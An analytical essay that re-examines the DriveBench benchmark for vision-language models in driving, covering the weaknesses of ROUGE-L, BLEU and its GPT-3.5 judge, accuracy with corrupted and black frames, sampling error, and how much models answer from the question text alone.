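An open-ended answer has no option to check, and the older solution is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose this sequence has *L* words, the model's answer has *m* and the reference has *n*. ROUGE-L combines the shared part of the answer, *L*/*m*, with the shared part of the reference, *L*/*n*. If both count equally, the score is

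$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

BLEU comes from machine translation research. It measures the share of the answer's single words that also appear in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, reduced if the answer is shorter than the reference.

One of DriveLM's reference answers begins "The action is to keep going at the same speed", which is ten words. Here is how two made-up answers would score against that sentence:

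| Answer | Right action? | *L* | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action is to speed up at the next junction | No | 6 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Maintain your current speed | Yes | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |

The wrong answer shares "the action is to" and "at the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 12/20. For BLEU, it matches seven of its ten words, four of its nine word pairs, two of its eight three-word sequences and one of its seven four-word sequences. The right answer shares only the word "speed" with the reference. The wrong answer scores higher on both measures because it repeats the reference's wording around the action.

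Long answers also get low ROUGE-L scores. The full reference, which adds a reason and a probability, has 24 words. A 200-word answer that contained all 24 in the right order could score at most 48/224, or 0.21. GPT-4o scores only 0.07 on the planning questions because it writes long answers, although its GPT score (76) is the highest of the 12 models.

Xie and colleagues report that DriveLM-Agent scores about 0.55 on ROUGE-L, while the other models score around 0.2. On the planning questions it scores 0.53, compared with 0.12 for Qwen2-VL 72B. But its GPT score for planning, 69, is lower than GPT-4o's, and on prediction it trails both GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B. They conclude that training on DriveLM mainly taught the model the template of the answers.

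The scores with black frames fit this explanation. DriveLM-Agent's ROUGE-L score for planning falls only from 0.53 to 0.47, as expected if most of the overlap comes from phrases that suit any scene. Its ROUGE-L scores for prediction can't be used to check this, because that row is identical to its row of perception accuracies and is probably a copying mistake. The model may also have learned more than the template. On the behaviour questions, where wording doesn't matter, it had the highest accuracy of the 12 models (44%), although it may have trained on those keyframes.

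### What the judge reads and what earns points

The GPT score should do better, since a language model can recognise a correct answer in different words. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, reads only text and never receives the camera frames. For a multiple-choice perception question, it gets the question, the correct option, a short description of the object from DriveLM, and the model's answer. For an open-ended perception question, it gets only the reference answer and the model's answer, because the reference already describes the important objects and how they are moving.

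DriveLM's original GPT score came from a prompt that contained just the two answers. Xie and colleagues added rubrics for each task and type of question. These are the two that they print in full:

| Multiple-choice rubric | Points | Open-ended rubric | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 50 | Action matches the reference | 20 |
| Recognising and describing the object | 10 | Motion matches the reference | 20 |
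| Location, visibility and surroundings | 15 | Suits the driving context | 15 |
| Awareness of weather or sensor limits | 15 | Awareness of traffic and obstacles | 15 |
| Clear reasoning and grammar | 10 | Conciseness and clarity | 20 |
| | | Grammar | 10 |

In the multiple-choice rubric, the 50 points for the option are all or nothing. A correct option with no explanation gets 50, and a wrong option with a flawless explanation could also get 50. Averaged over many questions, the score should be

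$$G = 50A + E$$

where *A* is accuracy as a fraction and *E* is the average mark for explanations, between 0 and 50. Because Xie and colleagues publish both *G* and *A* for the perception questions, it is possible to check whether the judge followed the rubric.

The judge apparently did not give LLaVA-NeXT full credit for its correct answers with black frames. The model chose the correct option 34.5% of the time, which is worth at least 17 points, but its GPT score is 4.2. InternVL2's score with black frames is oddly high. The model was right 23.5% of the time and scored 52.5, so its explanations must have earned 41 of the 50 available points, compared with 18 with clean frames. One possible cause is that the accuracy program and the judge disagreed about which option a response had chosen, for example when it named no letter.

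When the frames go black, InternVL2's GPT score rises by six points while its accuracy falls by 33, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about the model. Xie and colleagues write that the GPT score agrees closely with accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and half the marks do depend on the option chosen. But the measures disagree for InternVL2 on black frames, which is one of the cases where agreement matters most.

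The open-ended rubric gives 30 of its 100 points for style (clarity, brevity and grammar), which an answer can earn without using the image. It has no separate criterion for whether the objects named in the answer are in the scene. In one example with simulated water on the lens, a vague answer from LLaVA-NeXT scored 58. The reference answer lists two black SUVs, a black sedan, a cyclist and a red light. LLaVA-NeXT listed the car in the foreground (which it took to be the ego vehicle), traffic lights, pedestrians and "other vehicles", which would suit almost any city street. It received 23 points for style, 35 for action, context and awareness, and none for motion.

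Xie and colleagues note that most of the models' answers to this question mentioned traffic signals and pedestrians that were not visible in the damaged images. The real scene did contain a red light and a person on a bicycle, so a guess based on ordinary city traffic could partly match the reference answer.

These examples may exaggerate how much fluency adds to a score. Across the 200 open-ended perception questions, the models' average scores with clean frames range from 10 to 29, below the 30 points for style alone. The judge must have given many answers far lower marks than those in the illustrations. In another illustrated scene, where some frames are missing, each of the four models gets the same mark on every line of the rubric as it does in the water example. Either the judge habitually gives certain marks to certain styles of answer, or someone copied the numbers from one figure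 to the other.

The worked examples show the rubrics for the other open-ended tasks. For planning, the judge gives up to 40 points for the right action, 20 for reasoning, 15 for the stated probability, 15 for context and safety, and 10 for conciseness. An answer that recommends the wrong action could still earn up to 60 points if it is well argued. For prediction, the judge gives up to 30 points for logical flow, clarity and grammar. The rest are for naming the right objects in the right order, describing them, and giving their state and a suitable response.

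### Good marks for invented answers

Qwen2-VL 72B scored 75 on the rear-camera question with a clean frame and 75 with a black one. Both answers received 50 points for the option, 5 for recognising the object, 5 for location, 10 for environmental conditions and 5 for clarity. Neither explanation mentions weather, lighting or the state of the camera, so it is unclear why each received the 10 points for environmental conditions.

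The judge's written comments contain two further mistakes that a better judge could have caught without seeing the frame. The judge credited the black-frame answer with relying on the visual description of a grey car, but the answer never mentions a grey car, and the description was in the judge's own prompt. The judge also praised the clean-frame answer's details about where the car was relative to the ego vehicle, although the camera name in the question shows that those details were wrong.

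In a planning example, the same model scored much higher without the image. The question was what the ego vehicle could do about an object in the back left camera. With the clean frame, the model mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign and recommended stopping. With a black frame, it guessed the object was "likely a pedestrian or a stationary object" and recommended slowing down or stopping. Both answers were wrong, because the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed.

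| Criterion | Clean frame | Black frame |
|---|---|---|
| Action (40) | 10 | 30 |
| Reasoning (20) | 15 | 15 |
| Probability (15) | 5 | 12 |
| Context and safety (15) | 5 | 12 |
| Conciseness (10) | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 43 | 77 |

Most of the 34-point gap comes from the scores for the recommended action, even though both answers recommended roughly the same one. The judge wrote that the black-frame answer accurately identified the need to slow down or stop. It seems to have accepted the pedestrian as a fact about the scene. The vaguer guess, "a stationary object", was also harder to contradict than a stop sign because it could mean almost anything.

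Simulated snow produced a similar result on a prediction question. Qwen2-VL 72B scored 58 when it named three parked vehicles from the clean frame, and 81 when it named two cars and a building from the snowy one. The snowy-frame answer received 18 of 20 points for category and visual description, compared with 10 for the clean-frame answer. Xie and colleagues present this as a failure of the judge, because the model fell back on naming a building when little traffic was still visible.

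The judge sometimes gives an invented answer a lower score. When random bit errors completely hid the car in the rear-camera question, GPT-4o still chose "Going ahead", citing the object's position near the centre of the image, and scored 80. With the clean frame, it also mentioned the lane and the road markings, and scored 100. The invented answer lost marks because it was less detailed, so a model that also made up some lane markings could have avoided the deduction.

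### Giving the judge more information

The mark also depends on what the judge knows. In one example, GPT-4o reports a large truck that is turning and partly blocking the road, and it recommends slowing down or stopping. The reference answer is again to keep the same speed. Xie and colleagues had the judge mark this response with three different prompts:

| What the judge received besides the rubric | Action (40) | Total (100) |
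|---|---|---|
| Reference and response | 35 | 86 |
| The same, plus the question | 25 | 65 |
| The same, plus the question and a description of the object | 20 | 60 |

The question probably helped because it shows that the object is in the rear camera, and a truck behind the car doesn't obstruct its path. But even when the judge had all the information, it gave half of the points for the action, although the recommendation contradicted the reference. This is a single response, so it shows that the marks can change with the prompt, but not by how much on average.

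A rubric can also lower the score of a correct answer. For another object in the rear camera, a model concluded that the ego vehicle should maintain its speed, which matched the reference. This answer scored 92 with a short prompt for only a number. It scored 73 with the full prompt and rubric, perhaps because the response also discussed stopping and changing lanes. Qwen2-VL 72B's wrong answer about the unseen motorcycle, which it invented from a black frame, scored 77, four points above the rubric score for the correct answer based on a clear frame.

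Xie and colleagues found that many answers received very similar scores when the scoring prompt contained only the reference and the response. Adding rubrics, questions and descriptions spread the scores out, which they treat as a sign of better judgement. It could be, but random scoring would also spread them out. Comparing these scores with human scores for the same answers would help show which explanation is right, but neither the preprint nor the supplement includes such a comparison.

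Xie and colleagues also point out that the judge can't account for physical danger that its prompt doesn't describe. In two scenes, the reference answer was to turn left. In the first, GPT-4o's answer was to prepare to steer right, where a white sedan was close enough to hit. In the second, its answer was to slow down on an empty road. The risky answer scored 86, and the harmless one scored 75.

### Why people's scores and models' scores don't compare

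Xie and colleagues asked people only to choose an option, because written explanations would have taken too long. They acknowledge that this makes the GPT score unfair to people. On the perception questions with clean frames, people chose the right option 93.3% of the time, which earned them 46.7 points. Their GPT score was 47.7, so they got only one of the 50 points available for explanations. InternVL2 scored higher with black frames (52.5), although it chose the right option less than a quarter of the time.

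The main results table also compares a perception score for people that covers only multiple-choice questions with model scores that average multiple-choice and open-ended results. GPT-4o's 35.4, for example, is the average of 41.9 on multiple-choice questions and 28.9 on open-ended ones. Every model except Dolphins did worse on the open-ended questions. The table also appears to understate how much the corruptions lower people's scores. It gives people an average perception score of 38.3 with corrupted frames, but the detailed results in the supplement average 32.4.

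In the behaviour column, the human GPT score with clean frames is 69.51, which matches the main paper's figure for people's accuracy. In the supplement, the GPT score of 65.0 is also close to the accuracy of 66.7%. A correct choice without an explanation seems to have earned about 100 points on the behaviour questions, compared with about 50 on the perception questions.

Some of the models' results have the same pattern. DriveLM-Agent, whose perception score suggests that it explained almost nothing, has a GPT score of 22 and an accuracy of 40% on perception, and a GPT score of 43 and an accuracy of 44% on behaviour. The judge probably used a different rubric for behaviour, or applied the same one differently. People's GPT score rose from 48 on perception to 70 on behaviour even though their accuracy was about 25 points lower, so the rise doesn't mean that they found behaviour easier.

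Accuracy is the fairer way to compare people with models, and Xie and colleagues use it to chart how much each lost when frames were corrupted. Only the two multiple-choice tasks, which make up 400 of the 1,261 core questions, have accuracy scores. For the other 861, the claim that models do about as well without clear frames depends on the judge's scores.

### Would a newer judge do better?

GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when DriveBench appeared, and newer language models used as judges agree with people fairly well in other fields. In *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark on hazards in logistics, a language model judged 100 open-ended answers three times each. Its three verdicts agreed in more than 93% of cases, and it agreed with human experts in more than 87%.

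*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared four judges, two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 2.5 models, on 250 answers from VLMs. The correlations between their marks ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Four people then rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's marks were, and the correlation was 0.82. Where agreement was low, the judge had usually matched keywords superficially or been too lenient. Rating a judge's marks is a weaker check than marking the answers independently, because people who have seen a mark may be inclined to accept it.

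High overall agreement with people doesn't show that a judge can detect invented details. If 10 of 100 answers contain invented details and the judge misses all 10 but is right about the rest, it agrees with people 90% of the time.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) measured this kind of error separately by comparing a GPT-4o judge's marks with those of human annotators on 120 descriptions of scientific figures. The judge was reasonably good at finding wrong numbers, with an F1 score of 0.70 (a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms). But it caught only about 7% of the invented content that the annotators had marked, because it accepted plausible fabrications as valid. It also marked descriptions as incomplete too often. A judge with both faults would favour a detailed invention over a short, honest answer. Road scenes may be easier or harder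 to judge than scientific figures, but the GPT-4o judge missed most of the inventions despite being a newer model than DriveBench's judge.

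## How far do scores fall when frames are corrupted, dropped or black?

Most models' scores change little when frames are corrupted, but more than half of the scores change by over five points when frames are black. Each of the 12 models has a GPT score for each of the four tasks, making 48 scores in all. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, 43 of the 48 stay within five points of the clean score, and the other five fall further. With black frames, only 22 stay within five points, while 22 fall by more than that and four rise by more than that. GPT-4o is the only model that stays within five points on all four tasks when frames are black.

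### GPT scores by task

The table gives GPT scores for six of the models. Each cell lists the score with clean frames, the average over the 15 corruptions, and the score with black frames.

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
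| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29.0 / 27.9 / 35.2 | 37.9 / 39.6 / 37.8 | 57.0 / 54.8 / 41.7 | 49.1 / 47.7 / 46.9 |
| InternVL2 | 32.4 / 32.7 / 33.6 | 45.5 / 37.9 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 55.3 / 34.6 | 54.6 / 40.8 / 20.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 / 28.3 | 45.1 / 38.2 / 4.9 | 31.9 / 28.4 / 46.3 | 36.8 / 37.9 / 39.2 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |

GPT-4o's text-only scores are close to its clean ones, as Xie and colleagues report, but their claim that "this trend persists across different tasks and models" is wrong for most of the other models on prediction. When the frames go black, Qwen2-VL 72B, Phi-3.5 and DriveLM-Agent all drop to about 5 out of 100, Oryx drops from 48.1 to 12.8, and Phi-3 and LLaVA-1.5 13B lose 17 and 13 points. There are only 61 prediction questions, but drops of 35 to 44 points are far too large to be sampling error.

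A score of 5 is also lower than a fluent but made-up answer should get, because the judge can give up to 30 points on this task for logic, clarity and grammar. Most of these responses probably declined to name any objects or were otherwise unusable. If they declined, the models with the lowest scores in the table may have behaved most sensibly. Dolphins' prediction score rose from 32.7 to 40.0 without any images.

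Black frames lower some models' planning scores and raise others'. InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL 7B and Phi-3 each lose between 13 and 19 points, but Phi-3.5 gains 14. Dolphins rises from 52.9 to 61.0, so it scores about the same on planning without any view of the road as Qwen2-VL 72B does with clean frames.

An average over all the corruptions can hide a very low score on one of them. Phi-3.5 averages 38.2 on prediction, but it scores 52.2 in rain and only 9.7 in simulated darkness. Its ROUGE-L score also falls in darkness, from 0.19 to 0.06, so the wording of its answers must have changed a lot. On the multiple-choice perception questions, however, it was slightly more accurate in darkness (58.0%) than with clean frames (56.5%). A model can therefore seem to depend on the image more for one type of question than for another, even when the keyframes and the corruption are the same.

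At least six scores in the main results table don't match the supplement, and Xie and colleagues repeat them in the README of the benchmark's software. The strangest mismatch is in Phi-3.5's scores on behaviour questions, which rise in the main table from 37.9 with clean frames to 49.1 with corrupted ones. In the supplement, the clean score is 36.8 and the 15 corrupted scores average 37.9, so the main table prints the corrupted average as the clean score. The main table also gives Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 the same black-frame perception score to two decimal places, but Phi-3's is about 21.5 in the supplement instead of the printed 28.3. The figures here are from the supplement wherever the two differ.

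### Perception accuracy for all 12 models

Accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions doesn't depend on the judge. The table gives Camera Crash and Frame Lost their own columns because they replace whole images with black. The column before them averages the other 13 corruptions, which leave at least some of the picture. The last column is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

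| Model | Clean | Other 13 corruptions | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | Black | Change, clean to black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 | −37.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 59.0 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 | −36.5 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 23.5 | −33.0 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 | −32.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 34.5 | −20.5 |
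| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 23.0 | −17.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | −2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 57.6 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 | +0.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | +2.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | +2.0 |

Accuracy drops by more than five points from clean frames in only 16 of the 156 combinations of 12 models and 13 corruptions. LLaVA-NeXT accounts for half of those drops. It falls from 55% to 37.5% when the image has fewer colours and to 41.5% in snow. Phi-3 falls to 33% in darkness and 36% with bit errors, and Oryx falls to 36% with zoom blur. GPT-4o's accuracy is highest in darkness, at 63.5%.

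These models had little accuracy to lose. The best of them scored 60% with clean frames, and always answering "Going ahead" scores 50%, so a model that stopped using the damaged image and fell back on the majority answer would lose ten points at most. People scored 93% with clean frames and could lose 43 points before reaching the same baseline. People's scores therefore fell more than the models' partly because they started higher.

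### Which differences are too small to count?

With 200 questions, a model's accuracy has a sampling error because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about seven points either way. With clean frames, Phi-3.5 scored 56.5%, GPT-4o 59% and Qwen2-VL 72B 60%. These scores are too close to rank the models.

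A comparison between clean and black frames can be more precise because the questions are the same. Only questions whose result changes matter. Let *b* be the number a model gets right only with the clean frame, and *c* the number it gets right only with the black one. The standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{change}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The published totals give the difference between *b* and *c* but not their sum, which is the number of questions that changed between right and wrong. GPT-4o was right on 118 questions with clean frames and 119 with black ones. If 40 questions changed, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the interval for the change in score would run from about −6 to +7. GPT-4o could therefore gain or lose a few points from the image without this test detecting it. The changes of two or three points for Phi-3.5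 and Qwen2-VL 7B are inconclusive for the same reason.

Sampling error is much too small to explain the six large drops. The smallest is DriveLM-Agent's, which fell 17 points, from 80 correct answers to 46. At most 126 answers can have changed between right and wrong, if the model got no question right both times, and even then the standard error is only 5.5 points. Calculated the same way, each of the other five drops is also more than three standard errors.

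Small improvements under individual corruptions deserve little attention. If no corruption had any effect, about eight of the 156 comparisons would still be expected to fall outside their 95% intervals by chance. Averaging over the 13 corruptions doesn't remove the problem, because every average uses the same 200 questions. In the main results table, Xie and colleagues highlight every score that is higher with damaged frames than with clean ones, including LLaVA-1.5 13B's perception score, which rises from 23.35 to 23.37.

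### Camera Crash and Frame Lost

Most of the models that fail with black frames also do badly when images are dropped. Qwen2-VL 72B scores 39% under Camera Crash and 29.5% under Frame Lost, compared with an average of 59% under the other 13 corruptions. Its average across all 15 corruptions is 4.3 points below its score on clean frames, but the gap is only one point without those two conditions, so most of the drop comes from questions where the model had no picture.

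GPT-4o scored 50% under Camera Crash and 51.5% under Frame Lost, which both mix clean and black images. These results are harder to explain, because the model scores about 59% with either kind alone and should score about the same with a mixture. LLaVA-NeXT also scored lower in both conditions than with all frames black. The drops could be partly chance, or the models may have responded differently to the black images in the separate runs.

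GPT-4o's planning score has the opposite anomaly, rising from 75.8 with clean frames to 84.1 under Camera Crash. With black frames it is 73.2. An eight-point rise across 600 planning questions is unlikely to be sampling error, but it's hard to believe that losing cameras improved the advice. No other corruption raised GPT-4o's planning score by more than two points.

For prediction, where the questions are about the whole scene, a model may need only one working camera to get its usual score. Qwen2-VL 72B scores 49.4 with clean frames, 34.8 under Frame Lost and 5.6 with all frames black. If DriveBench uses RoboBEV's hard setting and drops each view independently, about a third of the keyframes lose all six views. If the model scores 5.6 on those, it must average about 49 on the rest, the same as with clean frames, although most of their cameras are black too. This estimate is rough, and for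 Oryx the same calculation gives a score on the remaining keyframes well above its clean score. But the Qwen2-VL estimate is consistent with the model answering normally as long as it has something to describe.

### The split with black frames

Six of the 12 models lose at least 17 points of perception accuracy when the frames are black, and the other six lose 2.5 points or less. For three of those six, the small drop is not evidence of robustness. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 score exactly 50% in all 17 conditions, which Xie and colleagues attribute to answering "Going ahead" every time. Dolphins answers only 14 of the 200 questions correctly with clean frames, so its accuracy could fall by at most 7 points. The other three models, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL 7B, beat the constant-answer baseline with clean frames and do about as well with black ones.

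The accuracy table in the main paper covers seven of the 12 models. It omits InternVL2, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent, which lose 33, 32 and 17 points, as well as LLaVA-1.5 7B and Dolphins, which lose nothing. Four of the seven models in the table keep their accuracy, compared with six of all 12, so the omissions make retained accuracy look only slightly more common than it is. The text beside the table says that "a significant portion" of the models lose little or no accuracy, which is a fair description of half. The supplement goes further, and overstates the text-only result, by saying that most models have no accuracy degradation "under corruptions or even text-only inputs".

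Even closely related models can respond very differently to black frames. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL scores 59% with clean frames and 56.5% with black ones, while the 72-billion version falls from 60% to 23.5%. Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, which are the same size and come from the same company, end up 41 points apart with black frames. A model's accuracy with clean frames is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy with black ones.

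### Behaviour accuracy starts near chance

The behaviour questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. With clean frames, seven of the models score between 21% and 30%, including GPT-4o at 25.5% and Qwen2-VL 72B at 23%. GPT-4o still scores 24% with black frames, but its score had little room to fall because it was already close to chance. A steady score at this level shows that the model can't do the task with either clean or black frames.

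DriveLM-Agent has the highest score with clean frames, 44%, but falls to 25.5% with black ones. It was trained on questions of this kind, and perhaps on the same keyframes, but that training evidently helped only when it had the image. Phi-3.5 scores above chance with both, at 36.5% for clean frames and 40% for black ones.

Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy on these questions rises from 23% to 36.5% without the image, while its GPT score falls from 51.3 to 39.5. The rise in accuracy is probably real, because it is about 2.5 standard errors even under the least favourable assumption about how many answers changed. With black frames, the model does better than chance on behaviour questions but much worse than chance on perception questions, so it can answer some questions from text.

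LLaVA-NeXT's behaviour accuracy is 33.5% with clean frames and 24% with black ones in the main paper, but 23% and 15% in the supplement. Accuracy drops by roughly eight to ten points in both, although the clean-frame score is above chance in the main paper and slightly below it in the supplement.

### Scores below chance

With three options per question, random guessing would get about 67 of the 200 perception questions right. With black frames, Phi-3 got 35, Oryx 38, DriveLM-Agent 46, and InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL 72B 47 each. Random guessing would very rarely score even as low as 47, so the models must have been doing something other than guessing at random.

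These models may have nearly always chosen the same turn. Left and right turns together make up half of the correct answers, so always choosing one of them would score about 25% if the two are equally common. This could explain the three scores near 23%, but Phi-3's and Oryx's scores are probably too low to be explained this way.

The other possibility is that some responses contained no valid choice, and the scoring program counted them as wrong. This must happen at least sometimes, because Dolphins got only one of 200 behaviour questions right with clean frames, and a model choosing among four options would almost never score that low. Xie and colleagues' maps of the models' answers include only responses that match one of the options, which implies that other responses didn't. When they mentioned the corruption in the question, some responses said it was "not possible to determine" how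 the object was moving, and accuracy fell.

When a frame is black, saying that the object can't be seen is safer than guessing "Going ahead", but the guess is right half of the time and the refusal is never scored as correct. Qwen2-VL 72B might have refused most of the questions it lost points on, although it did answer the rear-camera question from a black frame.

The GPT scores give some indirect evidence because they cover the whole response. Half of the points are for the correct option, so if explanations earn as much with black frames as with clean ones, the GPT score should fall by half a point for each percentage point of accuracy lost. The table compares this expected change with the actual one.

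| Model | Change in accuracy | Expected change in GPT score | Actual change in GPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | −37.0 | −18.5 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | −36.5 | −18.3 | −16.6 |
| InternVL2 | −33.0 | −16.5 | +5.9 |
| Oryx | −32.0 | −16.0 | +2.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −20.5 | −10.3 | −28.8 |
| DriveLM-Agent | −17.0 | −8.5 | −9.9 |

The two measures agree well for Qwen2-VL 72B and DriveLM-Agent, so these models probably chose the correct option much less often. They may have chosen a wrong option or none. LLaVA-NeXT's GPT score fell further than expected.

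The judge's scores don't confirm the collapse for Phi-3, InternVL2 and Oryx. The rubric rewards awareness of sensor limits, so these models' explanations might have earned many more points with black frames, for example by mentioning that the camera had failed. Or the judge may have given credit for correct answers that the program missed, such as "the vehicle is probably continuing straight".

### InternVL2's runs may not be comparable

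InternVL2's ROUGE-L score for planning is about 0.04 with clean frames, fog, dropped cameras (Camera Crash) and bit errors, but between 0.09 and 0.12 in the other 13 conditions, including black frames. Long answers lower ROUGE-L, so InternVL2 probably wrote much longer answers in the first four conditions. The images in those four conditions don't look alike, so they are an unlikely cause. The runs may have differed in some setting, such as the prompt or the maximum length.

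InternVL2's accuracy on the behaviour questions splits the same way, at 25% to 28% in those four conditions and 9% to 23.5% in the others. It scores 9% on frames that are brighter than normal, but 28% on frames with bit errors. If the settings did differ, its scores on clean and black frames can't be compared fairly on any task.

This could also explain why InternVL2's 50.5% perception accuracy under Camera Crash is so high. The results for Qwen2-VL 72B and Phi-3 suggest that about 58% of the images in that condition were black. To reach 50.5% overall, InternVL2 would have needed to answer about 46% of the black-image questions correctly, twice its accuracy in the text-only run, so its true loss without images might be closer to 10 points than 33. This calculation depends on several assumptions, but it's a reason not to use InternVL2 as a leading example of a model that needs the image.

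### What the published material leaves unsettled

The accuracy scores depend heavily on how the program finds the chosen option in a response. Neither the paper, its supplement nor the software's README describes the rule. The program can't have required the whole response to match the correct answer exactly, because the models were told to explain their choices and nearly all of them would have scored close to zero.

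There are several ways to extract the choice from a response. The *Quickstart* guide for VLMEvalKit, a different evaluation toolkit, describes using a language model or searching the response for strings such as "A", "B" and "C". A language model could recognise a correct answer that names no letter, which a string search could miss. A string search could also pick up the letter of an option that the response mentions only to reject.

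drive-bench's dataset page has a file of test questions, but a question file can't show how the program marked the answers. To settle the matter, researchers would need the original responses, or at least a count for each model of how many chose each option and how many chose none. With those counts, it would be clear whether Qwen2-VL 72B's 153 failures with black frames were mostly wrong guesses or mostly refusals, and whether Phi-3, InternVL2 and Oryx really did as badly as their accuracy suggests.

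## What lets a model answer without seeing the road?

A model that answers a driving question correctly from a black frame must be using the question or its training. It may default to the majority answer. It may use the coordinate cue (the camera name and pixel position in the question) to guess what a vehicle in that place is doing. Or it may apply general driving knowledge, such as that keeping a safe distance is nearly always good advice. These sources overlap, since a position in the rear view is a useful clue only if the model has learned how traffic behind a car usually moves.

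In the preprint, Xie and colleagues suggest in the caption of their accuracy table that the models rely mainly on majority bias. In the ICCV version of the caption, they cite general knowledge instead. Their extra experiments make it possible to estimate how much the majority answer, the coordinates and the image each contribute, but only for one model on one task.

### Always choosing "Going ahead"

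The two LLaVA-1.5 models are the clearest case of models giving the majority answer. They scored a constant 50%, but other mixtures of answers could also produce that score, so Xie and colleagues checked which options LLaVA-1.5 had chosen. It had answered "Going ahead" whatever the frame showed.

LLaVA-1.5 does use images to answer some questions. The 13-billion-parameter version's prediction score falls from 37 to 24 when the frames are black. On the perception questions, however, the image never changes its choice.

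The majority answer can't fully explain the scores of the three models that beat 50% with black frames. GPT-4o answered 119 questions correctly without an image. At most 100 of those can be "Going ahead" questions, so it must have answered correctly about at least 19 turning vehicles. The equivalent minimum is 17 for Phi-3.5 and 13 for Qwen2-VL 7B. Some of these could be lucky guesses, but the models evidently didn't give the same answer every time.

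### Replacing the coordinates with a red box

To find out how much the coordinates help, Xie and colleagues removed them from the question. They drew a red box around the object in the image and asked Qwen2-VL 7B about the moving status of the object inside the box. With a black frame, the box disappears along with the scene, and the question no longer has a position in it. These are the model's accuracies on the 200 perception questions:

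| How the question identifies the object | Black frame | Clean frame |
|---|---|---|
| Red box in the image | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Camera name and coordinates in the text | 56.5% | 59.0% |

When the box question comes with a black frame, the model receives almost the same input every time, apart from the order of the options, so it cannot tell a turning car from one going ahead. Xie and colleagues report that it constantly chose "Going ahead", which gives the 50.0%.

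Adding the coordinates while keeping the frame black raises accuracy by 6.5 points, or 13 questions, and this gain comes from the text. Replacing the black frame with the clean image raises accuracy by another 2.5 points, or five questions. By this count, the model answers 18 more questions correctly than the constant-answer baseline, and it could have got 13 of them from the text alone.

However, the split depends on the order of the steps. Starting again from 50.0%, adding the clean image with its box adds 12 correct answers, and then switching from the box to coordinates adds six more. The image therefore adds 12 correct answers without the coordinates and five with them, as one would expect if the two often give the same information. Averaging the two orders credits the image with 8.5 of the 18 added answers and the coordinates with 9.5, so the image's contribution is not negligible.

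All these steps are small enough for chance to matter. The clean image gained five questions, at best by correcting five answers and spoiling none. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16, so the image's 2.5-point gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 13 questions gained from the coordinates are better evidence, but only if few answers changed for the worse. That gain is outside the 95% range for chance if the coordinates corrected 28 answers and spoiled 15, but not if they corrected 29 and spoiled 16. Xie and colleagues publish only the totals, so it isn't clear whether the gain is outside that range.

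The corrupted frames give some further support. Qwen2-VL 7B scored higher with coordinates than with the box in all 17 conditions, by 2.5 to 10.5 points. The conditions share the same 200 questions, so this is much weaker evidence than 17 independent results, but it does show that the advantage doesn't come from one unusual run.

With the box, accuracy falls from 56% with clean frames to between 48.5% and 49.5% with snow, lost frames, zoom blur, bit errors or fewer colours, although Xie and colleagues write that it remains largely unchanged across corruptions. With coordinates, the model scores at least 54.5% under each of those corruptions, and its accuracy in snow is a point higher than with clean frames. Across all 15 corruptions, accuracy falls by an average of 3.1 points with the box and 0.8 with coordinates. The text seems to supply some of the information missing from the damaged image,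 so including coordinates in a question makes the model look more robust than it is.

Another possible reason for the larger drop is that snow or bit errors made the box itself hard to find, if Xie and colleagues drew it before corrupting the image. In a clean image, a model could also guess from the box's position, such as the far left, without recognising which way the car is facing. Drawing the red box on an otherwise black frame would show how much a visible position helps on its own, but the experiment doesn't include that condition.

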